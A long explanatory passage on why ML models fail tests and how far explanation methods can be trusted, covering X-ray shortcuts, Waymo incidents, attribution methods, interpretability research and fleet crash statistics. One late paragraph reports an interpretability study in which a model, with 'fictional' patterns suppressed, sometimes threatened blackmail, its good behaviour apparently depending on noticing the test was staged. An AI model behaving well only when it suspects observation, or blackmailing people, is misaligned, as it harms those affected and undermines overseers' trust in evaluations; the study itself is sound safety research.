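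The shortcut was the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the NIH, and a network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. The rule therefore ranks a random pair correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73. In another 25% of pairs both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half:

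AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. They then selected training X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals. When they made one hospital's rate ten times the other's, the network's score rose on X-rays from those hospitals but not on the ones from Indiana. This experiment is better evidence than the original drop, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

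A test at an outside hospital exposed this fault, but such tests can miss others. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half their performance on outside data. Some of the remaining performance was also suspect, because cues such as the patient's position were correlated with the diagnosis in the outside data too.

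Looking inside the model helped in that case. Maps of the parts of each image that influenced the predictions highlighted the markers radiographers use to label left and right, and the predictions changed when the researchers swapped markers between images. But *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that explanation methods worked poorly when the user didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if it was something like a blurred background. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reports that even contrast and sharpness can serve as shortcuts in X-rays.

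Newer models still use shortcuts. Models that combine vision and language may rely on an image's background even when the object is missing, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). *PragMatch* (2026) cites a simple test in which Chi and colleagues removed the diagrams from questions about diagrams, and the models still scored above chance. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most search methods start from a defined task on which the model does badly, which makes it harder to look for a shortcut nobody suspects.

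### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training data may also fail to settle which of several rules a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a daily rate of

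β − 1/D

so early data can reveal only this difference. Take β = 0.3 with D = 10, and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But each patient infects R = βD others, which is 3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

1 − (1 + ln R) / R

or 30% in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

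This model has only two numbers, so anyone can read it. The numbers alone don't show which version is right, but a doctor who knew that patients stay infectious for about ten days could reject the second. Nobody can check a large network's weights against outside knowledge in this way.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network with the same data and code. The copies differed only in the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested the copies on ordinary and altered photographs.

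| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. The results of ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

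These networks are old, but the researchers found the same problem in a larger and more accurate one. The problem matters for any product whose model is retrained regularly. A new version with the same score as the last may behave differently in conditions that the main test leaves out, so engineers have to repeat the special tests for those conditions after each retraining. Those tests are enough if engineers know which conditions matter.

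Examining a model's inner workings could help when tests don't show which rule it has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could fit the training data either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. Every model scored at least 99% on ordinary test strings, but they disagreed about strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. A few models followed neither rule on these strings and judged them by the first bracket.

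From the brackets each model gave most weight to on ordinary strings, the researchers could usually predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. They could not have predicted this from the ordinary test. However, when they disabled the relevant parts of the models, they found that some worked against the rule their presence predicted. The patterns were useful clues but did not explain how the models worked. The models were also tiny, and the task was artificial. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for interpretability research.

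### Floods and a blackout

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained and tested on and the conditions it is used in. Some shifts are permanent, such as a change of camera, while others are rare events that hardly affect average accuracy. If one test scene in 10,000 shows a flooded road, a model that fails on every flood loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

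On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas, but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

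The car detected the water but responded to it wrongly, so a test of whether it recognised floods would have missed the fault. A test with deep water on a fast road would probably have exposed it without anyone examining the network's inner workings, but someone had to think of running that test. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This reduces the danger but doesn't change how a car responds to deep water. In November, floods stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco even though the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a register of incidents.

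The International Transport Forum warns that tests based on set scenarios give less assurance about rare cases, because data on those cases are scarce. Manufacturers that know the scenarios in advance may also build cars that handle those and little else. The Forum recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and choose some at random. Research on shortcuts, the misleading correlations that models can rely on, has found a similar problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a method that scored very well in the original test even on the group it handled worst, but whose score fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of that group changed.

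Some failures appear only when many cars are on the road. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a backlog of requests caused delays, which added to congestion.

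The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. To see why it could fail suddenly, suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute. Waits stay short if cars send 90 a minute, but if they send 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a car waits six minutes for an answer. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which engineers can easily miss if they treat each car as independent. Reading the driving model would not have revealed the backlog, because it came from the confirmation procedure, which people had designed and could already read. A simulation of the whole fleet in a large blackout might have revealed the problem.

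### Inputs made to deceive

Someone who benefits from a model's mistakes can look for inputs that cause them. Geirhos and colleagues note that changes too small for a person to see can completely derail an image-recognition network. Random noise rarely has this effect, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every input changes by 0.01. If the changes all push the total the same way, it moves by

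10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If 10,000 small changes to a model's input each move its output by 0.0001, all in the same direction, the output moves by 1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times less. A model can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberate change.

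D'Amour and colleagues connected this to underspecification. In a mathematical model of networks with equal test scores, they chose a small change to the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error but barely affected another that differed only in its random weights. The weakness depended on chance in training, and the ordinary test score did not reveal it.

People can deceive a ranking system without knowing its weights, even if it isn't a neural network. One of Google's early signals judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. In the call documented by the US Department of Justice, Nayak explained that advertisers responded with content farms, built to appear in search results and show ads. Google's engineers had to develop new signals that promoted better pages. Google also avoids ranking pages by predicted clicks alone, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate.

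Engineers could understand the link signal, but this did not protect it, since advertisers may find such a rule easy to understand too. Understanding the signal helped more with repairing it, which is why, according to Kim, Google builds most signals by hand. Better tests would have helped only if they included deceptive pages built for the purpose, and engineers would have to build new ones as advertisers changed their methods.

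### Clicks that confirmed the ranking

In a feedback loop, a system learns from behaviour that it helped to cause. For example, an early click signal that Nayak described to Allan compared how often people clicked on a link with how often Google had shown it. Because people tend to click on whatever comes first, the signal favoured whichever link Google had already placed first. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable and get the most clicks without being better than the second.

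Suppose people click on a typical first link 30% of the time and on a typical second link 10% of the time. Page A is typical, and Google has put it first. Page B is 20% more appealing but is in second place, so it gets clicks 12% of the time. The signal is the raw click rate, which is higher for A, so Google keeps A first. The next month's clicks look the same and appear to confirm the decision.

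One simple correction is to divide each page's click rate by the usual rate for its position:

A: 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.0
B: 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2

B now comes out ahead. A Google engineer modified the signal to account for position, although the public notes don't include the formula.

A model trained on the uncorrected clicks would have passed an ordinary test. If engineers had tested it on click records held back from training, its prediction that link A would get more clicks would have been correct. More records from the same system would only have made them more confident. They needed a different kind of test, such as showing the two links in the opposite order to a random sample of users, or asking raters to compare the pages without seeing their positions. Reading the signal's formula would not have exposed the bias either, because the formula was simple and worked as intended, and the bias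 came from how Google had collected the clicks.

Recommendation feeds are vulnerable to the same problem. X's model learns from reactions to posts that earlier versions of the system selected. A post that nobody saw can't get likes, so the model can't learn from them that leaving it out was a mistake.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most published scores are for a single attempt at each question, but a product has to work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test by Google researchers, measures the difference. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

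The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

Some of this fall occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 16 in a row right with probability 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they got right only some of the time. A single try can easily miss the second kind, so finding them takes repeated tests.

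Small changes to a question could greatly affect whether models answered it correctly. In one group of four spatial question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had overlooked a changed detail and solved a familiar puzzle instead, or had accepted a false assumption. This looks like a shortcut, since the familiar answer is usually correct.

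Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more computation did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had more time to reason, its consistency rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 on visual ones. People, by contrast, made the fewest errors on visual questions and more on mathematics and logic. Engineers who test mainly what they find difficult could therefore miss the questions on which a model is least reliable.

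The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test from the same month, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

The most common mistake in Humanity's First Exam, at 31% of wrong answers, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. This fits Waymo's experience that general-purpose models are too poor at judging positions to drive by themselves. The exam tested such models on still images, so its results don't measure how well any car drives.

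## Methods for explaining a model, and how far they can be trusted

Tests can show that a model fails without showing why, and they miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Engineers use explanation methods to help with both problems. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. Readers usually can't tell whether a plausible explanation is faithful.

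### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An attribution method takes in a finished model and one input, and returns a number for each feature of that input, meant to show how much the feature contributed to the output. The best-known numbers of this kind are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players, and a method called SHAP has made them a common tool in machine learning. The formula, adapted from *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), is

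φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum covers every set S of features that includes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is how much this average changes when feature i joins the other features in S. The factorials weight these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the features could join.

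With two features, both weights are ½. In an invented example, a feed's model predicts on average a 2% chance that a certain user will reply to a post. If only the post's subject is known, the prediction is 4%, and if only the author is known, it is 3%. With both, it is 9%. The Shapley values, in percentage points, are

Subject: ½(4 − 2) + ½(9 − 3) = 4
Author: ½(3 − 2) + ½(9 − 4) = 3

The contributions of the subject and the author add up to 7, the difference between this prediction and the average. The subject alone adds 2 points and the author alone adds 1, so their combination accounts for the other 4, which the formula splits equally between them.

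Shapley values are the only attributions with four attractive properties, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). One is that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. Another is that a feature the model ignores gets no credit, but this holds in only one version of the method. The other version fills in unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones, so an ignored feature can get credit for being correlated with one the model uses.

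Exact values also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with every added feature. Twenty features have about a million sets, and the 6,000 features of Twitter's 2023 ranking system have far more than any computer could work through. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Software often has to estimate the values instead.

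Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which one feature settles the output but the scores suggest otherwise. A small invented model with two switches, A and B, has the same fault. When A is on, the output is 1, whatever B is. When A is off, the output is 2 if B is on and −2 if B is off. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5. With only A known to be on, it is 1, and with only B known to be on, it is 1.5. When both are on, the Shapley values are

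A: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1.5) = 0
B: ½(1.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

The calculation gives B all the credit and A none, even though A determined the output by itself and turning B off would change nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how far each switch moved the output from its average, which includes B's effect in cases where A is off. Finding out what would have changed the result requires a different calculation.

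*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In Pomerleau's highway images, for example, grass and lane markings moved together, so one network could have steered by the grass and another by the markings, with equal scores. A faithful ranking would put grass first for one network and markings first for the other, so it could change whenever engineers retrained the model. A stable ranking would be wrong for one of the two. Leaving grass and markings unranked would avoid both problems but make the ranking incomplete. The paper's remedy is to combine attributions from many models. This describes what such models tend to use, whereas an engineer investigating a crash wants to know what one particular model used.

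### Heat maps that ignored the model

For images, attribution methods usually return a saliency map, a version of the picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, until no learned weights remained. A map that explains the network should change when the weights do. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's later layers. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers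 randomised. So did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backprop.

Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had gone. They also ran an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. Its output looked much like the maps that had failed the test. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

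A second test used networks trained on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later work has qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the model's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the images used. Guided Backprop passed when the images were made to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. This weakens the case against Guided Backprop, but passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and for ordinary photographs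 nobody knows what the correct map would be.

### Models that people can read

Engineers can avoid unfaithful explanations by choosing a model simple enough to read. The simplest is a sparse scoring rule, a short list of conditions worth whole numbers of points. A hypothetical rule for hiding spam might give a post 2 points if the account is less than a week old, 1 if the post contains a link, and 3 if the account has been blocked five or more times. It would hide any post with at least 4 points, and the post's author could check the sum by hand.

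A generalised additive model is more flexible. It takes in the features of one case, looks up each on its own curve and adds the results:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training sets the constant b and the shape of each curve. Anyone can plot the curves and read off what each feature contributed, so the model needs no separate explanation. Google's sum of logarithms is a simple model of this type. A version called a GA²M adds terms for pairs of features, which engineers can draw as contour maps.

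Additive models lose little accuracy on data that fit in a spreadsheet. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on 430 data sets. Neither type was consistently better on the most common measures of accuracy, and the additive models did particularly well on smaller data sets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes an earlier comparison on 20 data sets, in which seven additive models were competitive with five opaque ones. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that boosted decision trees, which are also opaque and add up the outputs of many small trees, generally beat deep networks on spreadsheet data.

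According to the same paper, deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Additive models are badly suited to images and text. In a spreadsheet, a column such as age means the same thing in every row, but one pixel may show a road in one image and a pedestrian's coat in the next, so a curve for that pixel can be of little use. Adding terms for pairs of pixels hardly helps, because a pedestrian covers many more than two pixels, and even ALVINN's 960 pixels form 460,320 pairs. Early readable recommenders also often predicted less accurately than those based on embeddings, according to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026).

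Additive models can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contour maps in popular GA²Ms are so irregular that a specialist can't compare them with what is known about the subject. He restricted each map to a single smooth hill. On six data sets, his models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as unrestricted GA²Ms. Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions require readable models is easier to accept for spreadsheet data like these than for camera images.

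### Finding concepts inside a network

Some researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network mean. Individual numbers are hard to label, and one leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to represent them. For example, two numbers could represent three subjects if cookery were (1, 0), football (0, 1) and politics (−1, −1). The first number would then rise for cookery and fall for politics, so it would have no single meaning.

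A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate such concepts. It takes in an embedding x and computes a longer list of numbers, a, from which it rebuilds the embedding as x̂:

a = ReLU(W₁(x − b))
x̂ = W₂a + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b is a learned list of numbers, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Some versions also keep only the largest few values in a. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. In the example, an autoencoder with three units could give each subject its own unit. Researchers then label each unit, often called a feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

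This method already works on recommenders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) found features with recognisable meanings in models that predict a user's next choice. When the researchers adjusted a feature, the recommendations changed in the way its label suggested, which is better evidence of what the feature does than the label alone. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) used the same method to study recommenders' bias towards popular items. In search, Google's engineers broke DeepRank's output into more familiar signals, though their method isn't in the public notes.

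Labels for features are less certain than they look. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists several limitations, including that one concept may split into several features and that people's expectations may bias the labels.

Features alone don't show how a model gets from input to output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, using attribution graphs. The researchers first trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, their method identifies which features influenced which others, adds "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, and removes minor connections. The result is a diagram of the remaining steps, called a circuit.

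In one example, the model had to give the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then checked this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced the names of other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it produced "Sacramento".

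This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted what a change inside the model would do and then made the change. But they got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a quicker method that lists the words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce later. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model showed activity linked to "spider" before it answered, though that word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing this activity with that for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The method is approximate and finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss many longer phrases. The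 patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

Researchers disagree about how much of a large network they will ever be able to understand. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to narrower practical problems. Ten months later, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and could study a network's neurons directly. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

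Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements from a newer Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Another AI model, given a short written description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This was an easy test, though, because the comparison passages were random. Even a rough description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would rule out most random passages, which have nothing to do with Colorado.

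*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted the neurons each model needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could follow that many at once, even if every neuron had a clear label. The results are compatible with the claim that single neurons have simple jobs, but they suggest that understanding neurons one by one may not be enough to understand a decision.

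Other researchers were sceptical for different reasons. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. There is no agreed way to measure this, so his figure and Cammarata's 90% are not estimates of the same thing.

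### Reasons that a model writes itself

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they produce a planned path. The sentence is far easier to read than an attribution graph, but something else may have determined the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four research models. They changed the text a model had written, kept the images the same and measured how far the path moved on average. Because any change of wording might move the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

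effect = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

For comparison, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives two of the effects as percentages of that movement. For scenes where the model's unedited text said left or right, the last column shows how often the path ended on that side.

| Model | Different decision written in | Text deleted | Path matched stated side |
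|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | About 0% | 7% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually named the correct side, left or right, but deleting the text moved the path more than writing in a different decision did. The camera images may have produced both the text and the path, so that they agreed without one causing the other. In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, the path responded most to a changed decision, yet the text predicted left or right no better than chance. That comparison may slightly underrate the Alpamayo models, because their text often describes a small nudge within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right.

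The researchers also edited the camera images to remove objects that the model had given as its reason. The model's new text never mentioned the missing object, so the text did depend on what the cameras showed. But the new path didn't always match the new text.

Two other studies had similar results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used 200 scenes to compare two versions of Alpamayo, one of which had received extra training. The extra training often improved the path even when the model's text stayed the same or got worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested ten driving models and found no correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it planned a path.

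Foutter and colleagues then rewarded a model during training when its description of the scene, its reasons and its path agreed with one another. This made the text more consistent and the model more responsive to unusual scenes. They warn that a model can still produce perfectly consistent text but compute its path without using that text. None of these studies tested the explanations that Waymo's or Tesla's models can generate, but those companies could run the same experiments on their own systems.

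### What users are told

Most people see a model's behaviour explained only in short notes, never through attribution scores or circuits. Facebook has attached such a note to advertisements since 2014, under the heading "Why am I seeing this ad?". According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), one part of the note lists the advertiser's targeting choices, such as location or interests, and another part, added in 2023, lists the user's past activity that influenced the choice of ad.

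The advertiser's choices are entries in a form, so Facebook can report them exactly. The list of past activity comes from learned models similar to the ones that deliver the ads, so part of the explanation is itself the output of an opaque model. An outsider can't tell from the explanation whether that activity affected the decision. Even a complete list of the advertiser's choices explains only why a user was eligible to see the ad, not why Facebook's model picked that user from all the eligible users.

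Users often can't work out for themselves why an item appears in their feed. In *FAIRY* (2019), 20 users on each of two platforms reported 2,410 items with no obvious connection to anything they had done, or about one per user per day over two months. *FAIRY* argues that the platforms are best placed to explain such items, but notes that other researchers had questioned Facebook's explanations.

A note explaining why a post was recommended can be accurate and still leave out most of what a user wants to know. If X told a user that a post ranked highly because its model predicted they would reply, the user would learn which reaction counted and might reply to fewer posts like it, but wouldn't learn why the model predicted a reply.

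### Debugging, appeals and safety claims

For debugging, an explanation only has to suggest a useful experiment. If a saliency map highlights the grass, an engineer can paint over the grass in the image and see whether the steering changes. If the map was misleading, she loses an afternoon. Unfaithful methods can therefore be useful to people who can test the model. Explanations can also help engineers find faults in the training data. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

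Someone contesting a decision usually can't run experiments to test an explanation, so it needs to be faithful already. With a scoring rule, someone whose post was hidden can show that her account was three weeks old and that the 2 points were a mistake. Shapley values could credit a feature that she could change without changing the result, as with switch B. A company could check for this by changing the feature and rerunning the model before sending the explanation. It could check the reasons a model writes for its own decisions in the same way, as Manalu and colleagues did.

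Safety claims are the hardest to support, because they cover inputs that nobody has tried. An additive model can support some of them, because an engineer can add up the highest points of all its curves to get an upper limit on its output for any input. An attribution for one image provides no such guarantee about other images. Waymo's list of detected objects can support a narrower claim about how reliably the encoder finds pedestrians in recorded scenes.

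Looking inside a network is more useful for disproving a safety claim than for establishing one. In a test scenario that gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a reason to blackmail an executive, the model never did. Its internal activity included patterns linked to "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its earlier behavior may have depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged. Finding no such patterns would have been weak evidence of safety, because the method detects only some of the concepts a model represents.

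## What miles driven can prove about safety

The main evidence that self-driving cars are safe is their record on public roads, because explanations of how a driving model works give little support to claims about untested situations. Anyone who knows how far a fleet has driven and how often it has crashed can estimate how dangerous it has been, without understanding the software. Rarer harms take more miles to estimate.

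### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile. Its chance of covering n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If r were high, a long run without deaths would be unlikely, so such a run is evidence that r is low. For 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the run must be so long that a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

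e^(−rn) = 0.05
n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

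NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that the fatality rate for 2025 was 1.10. At that rate, a fleet would need 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that the rate fell to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026. A fleet would then need 303 million miles, because it takes more miles to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers when human drivers are themselves safer.

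By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance required at the 2025 rate. But the formula assumes no deaths, and each death increases the distance required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as a single category. Its figures imply three crashes in that category, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national death rate is also a poor standard for its cars, since it includes rural highways and motorcycles.

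One death would not show that the cars were less safe than human drivers either. A fleet five times as safe as the national average would average 0.6 deaths per 272 million miles, and would have a 45% chance of at least one over that distance.

Small improvements take many more miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles to demonstrate. This is why the published comparisons deal mostly with injuries.

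### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple calculation that assumes the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
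|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance could not plausibly produce differences this large. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

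The human figures come from state records of police-reported crashes and passenger-vehicle miles, excluding freeways. Police never hear about many human crashes, but Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

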